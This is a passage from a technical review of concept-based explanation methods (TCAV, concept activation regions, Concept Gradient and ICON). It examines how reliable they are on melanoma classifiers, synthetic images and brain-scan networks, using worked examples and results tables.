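The heat maps of spatial norms mostly matched what Nicolson and colleagues expected. For every medical concept, the vectors were strongest in the centre at all layers, because ISIC photographs have the lesion in the middle. The vectors for dark corners were strongest in the corners in earlier layers. These differences faded in later layers, where the classifiers for dark corners and dark borders also became less accurate. The earlier layers therefore probably represent these two concepts better.

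The vectors for dark borders, however, were strong mainly along the top edge. Someone using them to find dark borders could miss those at the bottom or the sides. Nicolson and colleagues suspected that the probe images had too many borders at the top, so they randomly flipped the images horizontally, vertically or both and refitted the vectors.

Flipping made the classifiers for all three confounders more accurate, which suggests that the probe images had been lopsided. Yet the maps for dark borders hardly changed. Because flipping had balanced the top and bottom of the images, Nicolson and colleagues conclude that the network itself encodes dark borders unevenly. The maps can't show whether this affects the diagnosis, but one could test it by adding the same black rectangle to the top and then to the bottom of a photograph and comparing the malignant output.

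### Two answers about rulers

With the flipped images, the confounders had significant scores in more layers. The network appeared to be sensitive to dark corners, although the scores varied a lot between vectors. For rulers, the score was above the null at layer 3.4, which suggests that a ruler makes the network more likely to call a lesion malignant, but below the null at layer 4.2, which suggests the opposite. The classifiers' accuracy at the two layers differed by less than one percentage point, so accuracy was no reason to trust one score over the other. Nicolson and colleagues draw no conclusion about rulers.

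But this comparison conflicts with their appendix, which rules out TCAV at layer 4.2. That is the last convolutional block of a ResNet-50, where each vector's score must be 0 or 1. Unless they changed the melanoma network's final layers, its score for rulers at layer 4.2 is the share of the 30 vectors that pointed towards "malignant", while the score at layer 3.4 also reflects differences between photographs.

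A share close to zero would still be good evidence that the "ruler" direction lowers the malignant output. A share near one half, like the one for neckties in InceptionV3, would mostly show that the vectors are unstable. Either way, the two ruler scores are a poor example of layers that treat a concept differently. Scores from layers 3.4 and 4.1 would make a fairer comparison.

Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) saw the same effect in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*. When they applied Captum's TCAV code with its default settings to the last layers of melanoma classifiers, 95.8% of the scores were exactly 0 or 1.

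### High agreement on the same concepts

Aslam and colleagues also trained networks on ISIC 2019 to detect melanoma and took their concepts from derm7pt. They used eight of the regular and irregular concepts, again with 70 images each. The negatives for all eight came from one pool of images in which some feature was "absent". The table, calculated from their results, gives the average agreement of five late layers with the penultimate layer, with the lowest and highest values in brackets.

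| Network | Pattern vectors | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.96 (0.885–1.000) | 0.73 (0.678–0.762) |
| InceptionV3 | 0.92 (0.720–1.000) | 0.74 (0.689–0.789) |
| DenseNet121 | 0.81 (0.548–0.947) | 0.84 (0.818–0.870) |

On ResNet50, the network closest to the case study, pattern vectors agree almost perfectly, while the support vector machine's agreement is not far above the 0.67 expected from unrelated scores. The pattern vectors' scores also varied less between runs, with an average standard deviation of 0.11, compared with 0.27 for the support vector machine. An analyst who wants scores that don't depend on the layer or the run has good reason to prefer pattern vectors here, but less reason with DenseNet121.

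None of this shows that the vector for "irregular streaks" represents irregular streaks. The agreement score compares each concept only with itself at another layer, so it doesn't depend on what the concepts are called. Swapping the labels on the folders for regular and irregular streaks would leave every agreement score the same but put the wrong label on every TCAV score for streaks. A folder of photographs that shared only a camera could also reach an agreement of 1.

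The pooled negatives could make matters worse. A photograph added to the pool because it has no pigment network can still show streaks, so the negatives for "irregular streaks" may include examples of that concept. The shared negatives also give all eight vectors a common component, and more precise vectors reproduce that component more faithfully at every layer.

### Networks trained to detect one feature

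To test whether a score matches its label, researchers need a network whose target they know. Rahman and colleagues trained such networks on skin photographs. They trained each one to distinguish images with high values of one checklist feature from images with low values, using another model's estimates of those values.

Their first network for "blue-whitish veil", a hazy bluish area over a lesion, went wrong in an instructive way. They trained it on the top and bottom quarters of the images, but only 41 of 33,126 images had an estimated value of 0.5 or more, so most of the "high" group had practically no veil. The two groups differed by just 0.33 standard deviations in veil and by 1.22 in vascular structures. When Rahman and colleagues used an image generator to vary one feature at a time, the network's output rose by 4.9 for vascular structures and by 1.2 for veil. (The generator was not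 good at adding veil, so the second figure may be too low.)

TCAV still ranked "veil" as the most important concept in six of eight settings. The concept images came from the same estimated values as the training labels, so they probably contained the same extra vascular structures. The "veil" vector matched what the network had learned, only a small part of which was veil.

Rahman and colleagues then trained 16 networks on pairs of images with the same diagnosis and similar values for the other six features. TCAV found the right feature in 11 of the 12 ResNet-50s and in none of the four vision transformers. So the method can work on skin photographs when the network depends on one feature. Melanoma classifiers are a harder case because they learn from photographs in which the features occur together.

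Rahman and colleagues also ran TCAV on a network trained with shuffled melanoma labels, which could not have learned what melanoma looks like. The largest gap between its scores and the null was 83% as large as the typical largest gap for the real melanoma classifiers. The network's output varied very little from image to image, but TCAV counts only the sign of each derivative, so a tiny, meaningless sensitivity can produce a high score. They tested only one such network, and the figure was lower, 65%, in the middle layers alone. Still, an analyst who sees a high score for "irregular streaks" should compare it with the score from a network trained on shuffled labels.

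Medical researchers still use the method. *MelanomaNet* (2025) fits vectors for asymmetry, irregular borders, multiple colours and large diameter in one layer of 1,280 numbers. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026) recommends TCAV for linking a model's predictions to features that pathologists know. It also recommends comparing the regions a model associates with a concept with experts' annotations, and repeating the test on images from other institutions. Both steps add information from outside the original probe images, which comparing layers can't do.

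The table lists what each check contributed to the case study of Nicolson and colleagues.

| Check | Finding | Effect on the conclusions |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier accuracy | At most 75% for medical concepts, 80–90% for confounders | Cast doubt on all the medical scores |
| Layers, medical concepts | Scores agree and look medically sensible | Seemed to allow "the network judges like a dermatologist" |
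| Similarity between concepts | Opposed concepts often have the most similar vectors | Blocked that conclusion |
| Heat maps | Medical concepts in the centre, dark corners in the corners, dark borders mainly at the top | Supported the vectors for dark corners, but not "dark borders" as a label for all four sides |
| Layers, rulers | Above the null at layer 3.4, below it at layer 4.2 | Blocked any conclusion about rulers |

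## Whether something other than a single direction works better

Checks like those on the melanoma classifier can show that a vector is unreliable, but they don't supply a better one. Three methods were designed to do so. Two, both from 2022, let a concept take a non-linear form. The third, ICON (2026), keeps linear directions but fits all the concepts together. Nicolson and colleagues analyze only vectors and describe regions and non-linear concepts as different representations, so their results don't show whether these methods have the same problems with layers, mixed concepts and location.

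### Regions of activation space

A network can separate its classes with flat boundaries even if no flat boundary separates examples with a concept from those without it. *Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) gives the example of a network that classifies tigers, zebras, lions and cows. The network's last step is linear, so training pushes the four classes into positions where flat boundaries can separate them. But training doesn't require a flat boundary between striped and plain animals. If tigers and zebras occupy opposite corners of a square, and lions and cows the other two, no straight line separates the striped animals from the plain ones.

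Their method uses a kernel, a function $\kappa$ that measures how close two activation vectors are. A common choice is $\kappa(a, b) = \exp(-\gamma^2 \lVert a - b \rVert^2)$, which is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 with distance. The concept density at a point is its average closeness to the $N$ positive examples minus its average closeness to the $N$ negative ones:

$$\rho(a) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \kappa(a, a_i^{+}) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \kappa(a, a_i^{-}).$$

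The concept's region is roughly where this density is positive. In practice, a support vector machine with the same kernel draws the boundary, because it uses fewer of the examples. In the earlier example with positive clusters at $(2, 0)$ and $(-2, 0)$ and negatives at $(0, 0)$, the difference of means was zero. With $\gamma = 1$, the density is about 0.48 at both positive clusters and −0.98 at the negatives, so the region covers both clusters.

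The importance score, TCAR, is the share of a class's examples whose activations lie inside the region. Crabbé and van der Schaar tested it on networks for handwritten digits, heartbeat recordings and bird species. The kernel classifiers detected concepts in new examples much more accurately than linear ones, especially in later layers. The table shows how closely each score correlated with the true share of a class's examples that have the concept.

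| Data | TCAR | TCAV |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Heartbeats | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Birds | 0.86 | 0.52 |

This comparison favours TCAR by design, because TCAR estimates that share, whereas TCAV measures how the output responds to the concept. The formula for TCAR doesn't include any part of the network after the chosen layer. If every zebra photograph shows grass and the layer encodes grass, "grass" has a TCAR score of 1 for zebras even if the later layers don't use it.

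Crabbé and van der Schaar also define a version that includes the output. They treat the gradient of the density as a local concept vector, which can differ from image to image, and multiply it by the gradient of the class output. With a linear kernel, the local vector is the difference of means, which is the pattern vector, for every image. With the distance-based kernel, it points towards the densest part of a cluster. In the example, it points outwards for an image at $(1.5, 0)$ but back inwards for one at $(2.5, 0)$. A step along it therefore makes an image more typical of the probe set, which doesn't always add more of the concept.

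A linear boundary was enough in one of their applications. They examined a network that predicts deaths from prostate cancer and found that it encoded the five grades doctors use. Their classifiers, which used a linear kernel, were 90% to 100% accurate.

The problem with layers remains, because the analyst still fits a separate region at each layer. Crabbé and van der Schaar prove that their explanations don't change when the activations are rotated or shifted. However, vectors from a standard linear support vector machine also have this property, and the step from one layer to the next usually does more than rotate or shift the activations. Concepts can still mix, because the classifier can use anything that tends to accompany the concept in the probe images, although Crabbé and van der Schaar report that their explanations are robust to changes in background.

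Location bias can even get worse. Take the earlier layer with one stripe detector at two positions, and suppose 80% of the positive images have stripes on the left. The pattern vector $(0.8, 0.2)$ still responds weakly to stripes on the right. With $\gamma = 1$, the density for stripes on the right is

$$0.2 + 0.8\,e^{-2} - e^{-1} \approx -0.06,$$

so by the density rule these images are outside the region, even though a fifth of the positive examples look just like them.

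### A concept as a function of the activations

Bai, Ravikumar and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Gradient*, keep TCAV's focus on sensitivity but let the concept be any smooth function $c(a)$ of the activations. To get this function, they fine-tune a copy of the network to predict the concept labels, leaving the layers up to the chosen one unchanged. For a class output $h$, the Concept Gradient of a single concept is

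$$\text{CG}(a) = \frac{\nabla c(a) \cdot \nabla h(a)}{\lVert \nabla c(a) \rVert^2}.$$

The shortest small step that raises the concept does so at a rate of one unit per $\nabla c / \lVert \nabla c \rVert^2$ of movement. The formula gives the rate at which the class output changes along that step. If the concept is linear, with $c(a) = v \cdot a + b$, then $\nabla c = v$ for every image and

$$\text{CG}(a) = \frac{v \cdot \nabla h(a)}{\lVert v \rVert^2}.$$

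This has the same sign as TCAV's directional derivative, so counting positive values gives the ordinary TCAV score.

Bai and colleagues first tested Concept Gradient on a network where the true importance of each concept was known, because the output was a weighted sum of two concepts that were sine functions of the inputs. The mean squared error in the estimated importance was 0.0036 for Concept Gradient and between 0.035 and 0.066 for CAVs in three hidden layers. Part of this difference may come from the units, because a CAV derivative measures the change in output per unit of activation rather than per unit of the concept.

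They then ranked 112 attributes by importance for each bird photograph and checked what percentage of the bird's real attributes were in the top 30. The average was about 98% for Concept Gradient in all three networks, compared with 61% to 73% for TCAV. Their introduction gives a lead of only 6% when each method uses its best layer. Like the TCAR comparison, this test measures how well a method finds attributes that are present, so a good attribute detector could pass it without any information about how the network identifies species.

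The general formula can treat correlated concepts jointly, which gives the effect of raising one while holding the others fixed. Suppose the output is $x_0 + x_1$ and the concepts are $c_0 = x_0$ and $c_1 = x_0 + 0.1\,x_1$. Treated separately, the concepts have effects of 1 and about 1.09. To raise $c_0$ by 1 while $c_1$ stays fixed, $x_1$ has to fall by 10, so the joint effect of $c_0$ is −9. On the bird photographs, the joint version found only 31% of the real attributes, compared with 27% for a random ranking. The joint effects may still be correct for the network, but they describe changes that probably never occur in real birds. Bai and colleagues therefore recommend treating each concept separately, which leaves the mixing problem unsolved.

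The choice of layer still matters even if the concept function is perfect. Suppose a layer has activations $(a_1, a_2)$, the concept is $a_1$ and the output is $a_1 + a_2$. The next layer has activations $(b_1, b_2) = (a_1, a_1 + a_2)$, so the concept is $b_1$ and the output is $b_2$. The Concept Gradient is 1 at the earlier layer, because raising $a_1$ with $a_2$ fixed raises the output. It is 0 at the later layer, because raising $b_1$ with $b_2$ fixed leaves the output unchanged. Everything in this example is linear, so allowing curved concepts doesn't remove the disagreement. Bai and colleagues suggest that future work look for a method that doesn't depend on the choice of representation.

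### Evidence from 2026 on whether concepts are straight

Recent work supports the idea that some concepts don't follow a straight line. *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) studied attributes with ordered values in text-to-image models and measured how far the average activations for intermediate values were from the line between the two extremes. These averages were well off the line for every concept tested, even after a correction for sampling noise, so a single vector can connect the extremes but doesn't pass through the averages in between.

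A single direction may be enough for concepts without such a scale. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) computed vectors for six colours from average activations on synthetic images of one coloured shape in varying positions. Adding these vectors changed the colour that three models identified in natural photographs, with at least 84.7% accuracy in each model. The paper also concludes that training a vector only to tell concepts apart can produce "shortcut" directions that don't generalise. This agrees with Pahde and colleagues' argument that the fitting method is often at fault, and suggests trying averages before adopting a curved representation.

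### How ICON fits all concepts together

Rane and colleagues used ICON (Independent Canonical concepts) to examine a skin-cancer classifier with an artificial microscope border. ICON estimates how much of the variation in a layer's activations each concept explains, given all the other labelled concepts and the outcome (the label the network learned to predict).

The calculation starts with two tables that have one row per image. $H$ contains the layer's activations, and $C$ contains the concept labels and the outcome. After rescaling every column to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, partial least squares finds a weighted sum of the activations and a weighted sum of the labels that vary together as much as possible:

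$$\max_{u,\,w}\ \operatorname{Cov}(Hu,\, Cw), \qquad \lVert u \rVert = \lVert w \rVert = 1.$$

ICON then subtracts from each table the part that its weighted sum accounts for, and repeats the search on the remainder. It stops when a new pair explains less than 1% of the total squared covariance between the tables. With only one label, $u$ is proportional to the covariance between the activations and that label, so it is a pattern vector for rescaled activations. ICON therefore still represents concepts by linear directions, but it chooses them using all the labels at once.

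For each pair, a regression on all the labels measures how much of the variance in $Hu$ they explain together. Dividing that variance among the labels is harder when they are correlated. ICON adds the labels to the regression one at a time, in order of the size of their weights in $w$, and credits each with only the variance that earlier labels did not explain. Variance that either of two labels could explain is therefore credited entirely to the one with the larger weight.

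This works well when only one of the concepts matters. Suppose a layer has a single activation equal to $c_1$, and $c_2$ has a correlation of 0.6 with it. $c_1$ has the larger weight and enters first, so it gets 100% of the variance and $c_2$ gets none, even though $c_2$ would seem to explain 36% on its own.

The rule is less convincing when both concepts matter. Suppose the activation is proportional to $c_1 + 0.9\,c_2$ and the concepts have a correlation of 0.8. The table compares four ways to divide the variance.

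| Rule | $c_1$ | $c_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Each concept on its own | 91% | 89% |
| ICON, larger weight first | 91% | 9% |
| Only what each adds to the other | 11% | 9% |
| Average over both orders (Shapley value) | 51% | 49% |

The concepts contribute almost equally, yet ICON assigns ten times as much importance to $c_1$. A slightly different sample of images could give $c_2$ the large share instead. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that the data can't determine which concept should get the shared variance, and describe their rule as a convention that reduces false alarms. A low ICON score therefore doesn't prove that a concept is irrelevant if a closely correlated concept has a high score.

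ICON also reports an unexplained share, which always adds up to 1 with the concepts' shares. In the skin-cancer models, the unexplained share was about 0.8 or more in every hidden layer. It may come from concepts that nobody labelled or from labelled concepts that the layer encodes non-linearly, and ICON can't distinguish the two. TCAV has no equivalent measure to show that the list of concepts may be incomplete.

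### The simulation

Rane and colleagues first tested ICON on small synthetic images of coloured shapes. Only 15 of the 100 concepts influenced the images, but 60 of the other 85 were correlated with one of those 15. They trained 90 networks and gave each method 500 images labelled with 30 of the concepts. They measured each concept's true importance by varying it and calculating the share of each layer's variance that it caused. The error in the table is half the sum of the absolute differences between the true and estimated shares, so 0 is perfect and 1 is completely wrong.

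| Layer | ICON | Best of seven other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Second-to-last hidden layer | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| Last hidden layer | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Output | 0.15 | 0.14 |

ICON did better mainly because it ignored concepts that were correlated with a real cause but had no effect themselves. When that correlation rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance of these concepts increased 8 to 12 times when measured by a linear classifier's accuracy, but by at most 20% when measured by ICON. ICON's error in the last hidden layer also stayed near 0.20 as the number of labelled concepts grew from 5 to 100. Still, an error of 0.34 means that about a third of the total importance went to the wrong concepts.

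The simulation favors ICON in two ways. First, the true importance is a share of variance, which ICON estimates and TCAV doesn't. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that the errors for CAVs partly reflect this difference in scale. The comparison with other methods of dividing variance is fairer, and ICON beat those methods too in the hidden layers. Second, the 15 concepts that influence the images are independent of each other, so the simulation never includes two correlated concepts that both matter, which is the case where ICON's rule is most likely to mislead.

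### Microscope borders and brain scans

In the skin-cancer experiment, Rane and colleagues trained ten networks with the microscope border on 0% to 90% of the melanoma pictures. At the output, the importance that ICON assigned to the border rose from about 0% to 43% as the networks depended more on it. The importance percentages from this experiment leave out the unexplained share.

They then examined the clean network, which was trained on images without the border, using test images in which the correlation between border and melanoma ranged from 0.30 to 0.94. ICON always assigned the border an importance below 1% in the last two layers. The importance based on a linear classifier's accuracy rose with the correlation, up to 12%. Scores from both classifier-weight vectors and pattern vectors stayed high and fluctuated. In a similar test with a timestamp, pattern vectors assigned it an importance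 of about 9%, while classifier-weight vectors produced values from 0.5% to 11% on very similar sets of images.

ICON's result is most informative at the lowest correlation. When the border and melanoma were only weakly correlated, ICON should have detected any strong effect of the border on the clean network's output. At a correlation of 0.94, the two share nearly all the variance they could explain, so the rule could attribute a real but weaker border effect to melanoma.

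The way Rane and colleagues converted the CAV scores may make them look worse than they should. They took the distance of each TCAV score from 0.5 and rescaled it so that the maximum is 1. At the class outputs, a single vector can score only 0 or 1, and both convert to 1, so an irrelevant concept can look as important as a relevant one. A fairer test would use earlier layers and the smooth votes of Schnoor and colleagues.

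ICON helps with comparisons between layers. In the early layers, both the clean network and one trained with the border on 40% of melanoma pictures encoded the border. The clean network discarded it in later layers, while the other kept it up to the output. The shares are on the same scale at every layer, so this change reflects how the network processes the border rather than a contradiction between scores. But a common scale doesn't show that a concept's directions at two layers have the same effect, which Rane and colleagues didn't test.

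Rane and colleagues also applied ICON to a network that predicts binge drinking from brain scans of middle-aged and older people. At the output, sex explained more variance than any other concept, and binge drinking explained almost no additional variance. The network was 60.0% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy fell to 53.3% after retraining on data in which sex and binge drinking were uncorrelated. This removed two thirds of the advantage over guessing, which supports ICON's explanation, though a small signal may remain because accuracy was still above chance. The linear classifiers also ranked sex highly, so ICON's contribution was to exclude several other candidates, such as body mass index. Rane and colleagues did not test CAVs on the scans.

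A second brain-scan network predicted age. ICON attributed about 77% of the variance in its predictions to age and left 22% unexplained. The linear classifiers ranked employment status as the most important concept after age, but a test that controlled for age and the other main candidates found that it had no significant effect on the predictions. The same test found small effects for the three concepts that ICON ranked highest after age.

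### Variance explained and sensitivity

ICON and TCAV can disagree even if both are correct. Suppose a layer has ten rescaled activations. Concept A determines nine of them, concept B determines the tenth, and the two concepts are independent. The class output is the negative of the tenth activation.

| | Concept A | Concept B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the layer's variance | 90% | 10% |
| Derivative of the output along the concept's vector | 0 | −1 |
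| Share of the output's variance | 0% | 100% |

At the hidden layer, ICON shows that the network mostly encodes A, while the derivative shows that only B affects the output. At the output, both methods identify B, but ICON doesn't show that B lowers the output. For example, ICON couldn't have shown whether rulers raise or lower the melanoma output.

The variance a concept explains also depends on which images the analyst uses. If no test photograph contains a ruler, rulers explain none of the variance, even if adding one would change the prediction a lot. TCAV can still measure how the prediction responds to rulers by using a ruler vector from a separate probe set.

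Other concept methods differ in the same way. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) shows that the gradient of the output with respect to the amount of a concept is TCAV's directional derivative. It contrasts this with CRAFT, which finds concepts automatically and estimates their importance with Sobol indices, the share of the output's variance that each concept causes. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) points out that variance-based scores are never negative and uses gradients instead, because a gradient's sign shows whether a concept supports or suppresses a class.

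ICON is therefore an alternative to TCAV only if an analyst uses ICON's shares to decide what drives a prediction. Rane and colleagues do this by following a concept through the layers to the output, but they acknowledge that the method is observational and recommend confirming its results with targeted tests. An analyst could sensibly use ICON to narrow a long list of correlated concepts, then change each remaining concept in the images and measure the effect on the output. The weights $u$ could also serve as concept vectors for TCAV. Rane and colleagues suggest testing whether steering a model along these directions has fewer side effects than steering with ordinary CAVs.

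### Location is still untested

None of the three replacements has been tested for whether a concept's score depends on where the concept appears in the image. Some concepts in the ICON simulation control a shape's position, but they test whether ICON can detect position, not whether its score for a concept like "striped" changes when the stripes move.

Concept Gradient could in principle handle location better than a vector. In the layer with one stripe detector at two positions, the concept function could be the larger of the two activations. Its gradient is $(1, 0)$ for an image with stripes on the left and $(0, 1)$ for one with stripes on the right. If the class output has gradient $(1, -2)$, the Concept Gradient is 1 for the first image and −2 for the second, so the analyst would see that the effect depends on the side. But a concept function trained only on stripes on the left could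 leave out the right side, just as a vector would. With ICON, an analyst could label "stripes on the left" and "stripes on the right" as separate concepts, but would have to suspect in advance that position matters.

Researchers can also keep the single direction and remove location information before fitting it. Rahman and colleagues did this in their tests of melanoma classifiers by averaging the activations over all positions.

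*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) builds a new network instead of explaining an existing one. The network checks every position for the same set of concepts and computes its output only from those concepts. Whichever layer the analyst chooses, each class output is exactly the sum of the concepts' contributions, and the analyst can trace each concept back to the pixels that activated it. The concepts come from a sparse autoencoder, so someone still has to work out what each one represents. A hospital with a trained melanoma classifier would also have to replace that classifier to get these explanations.
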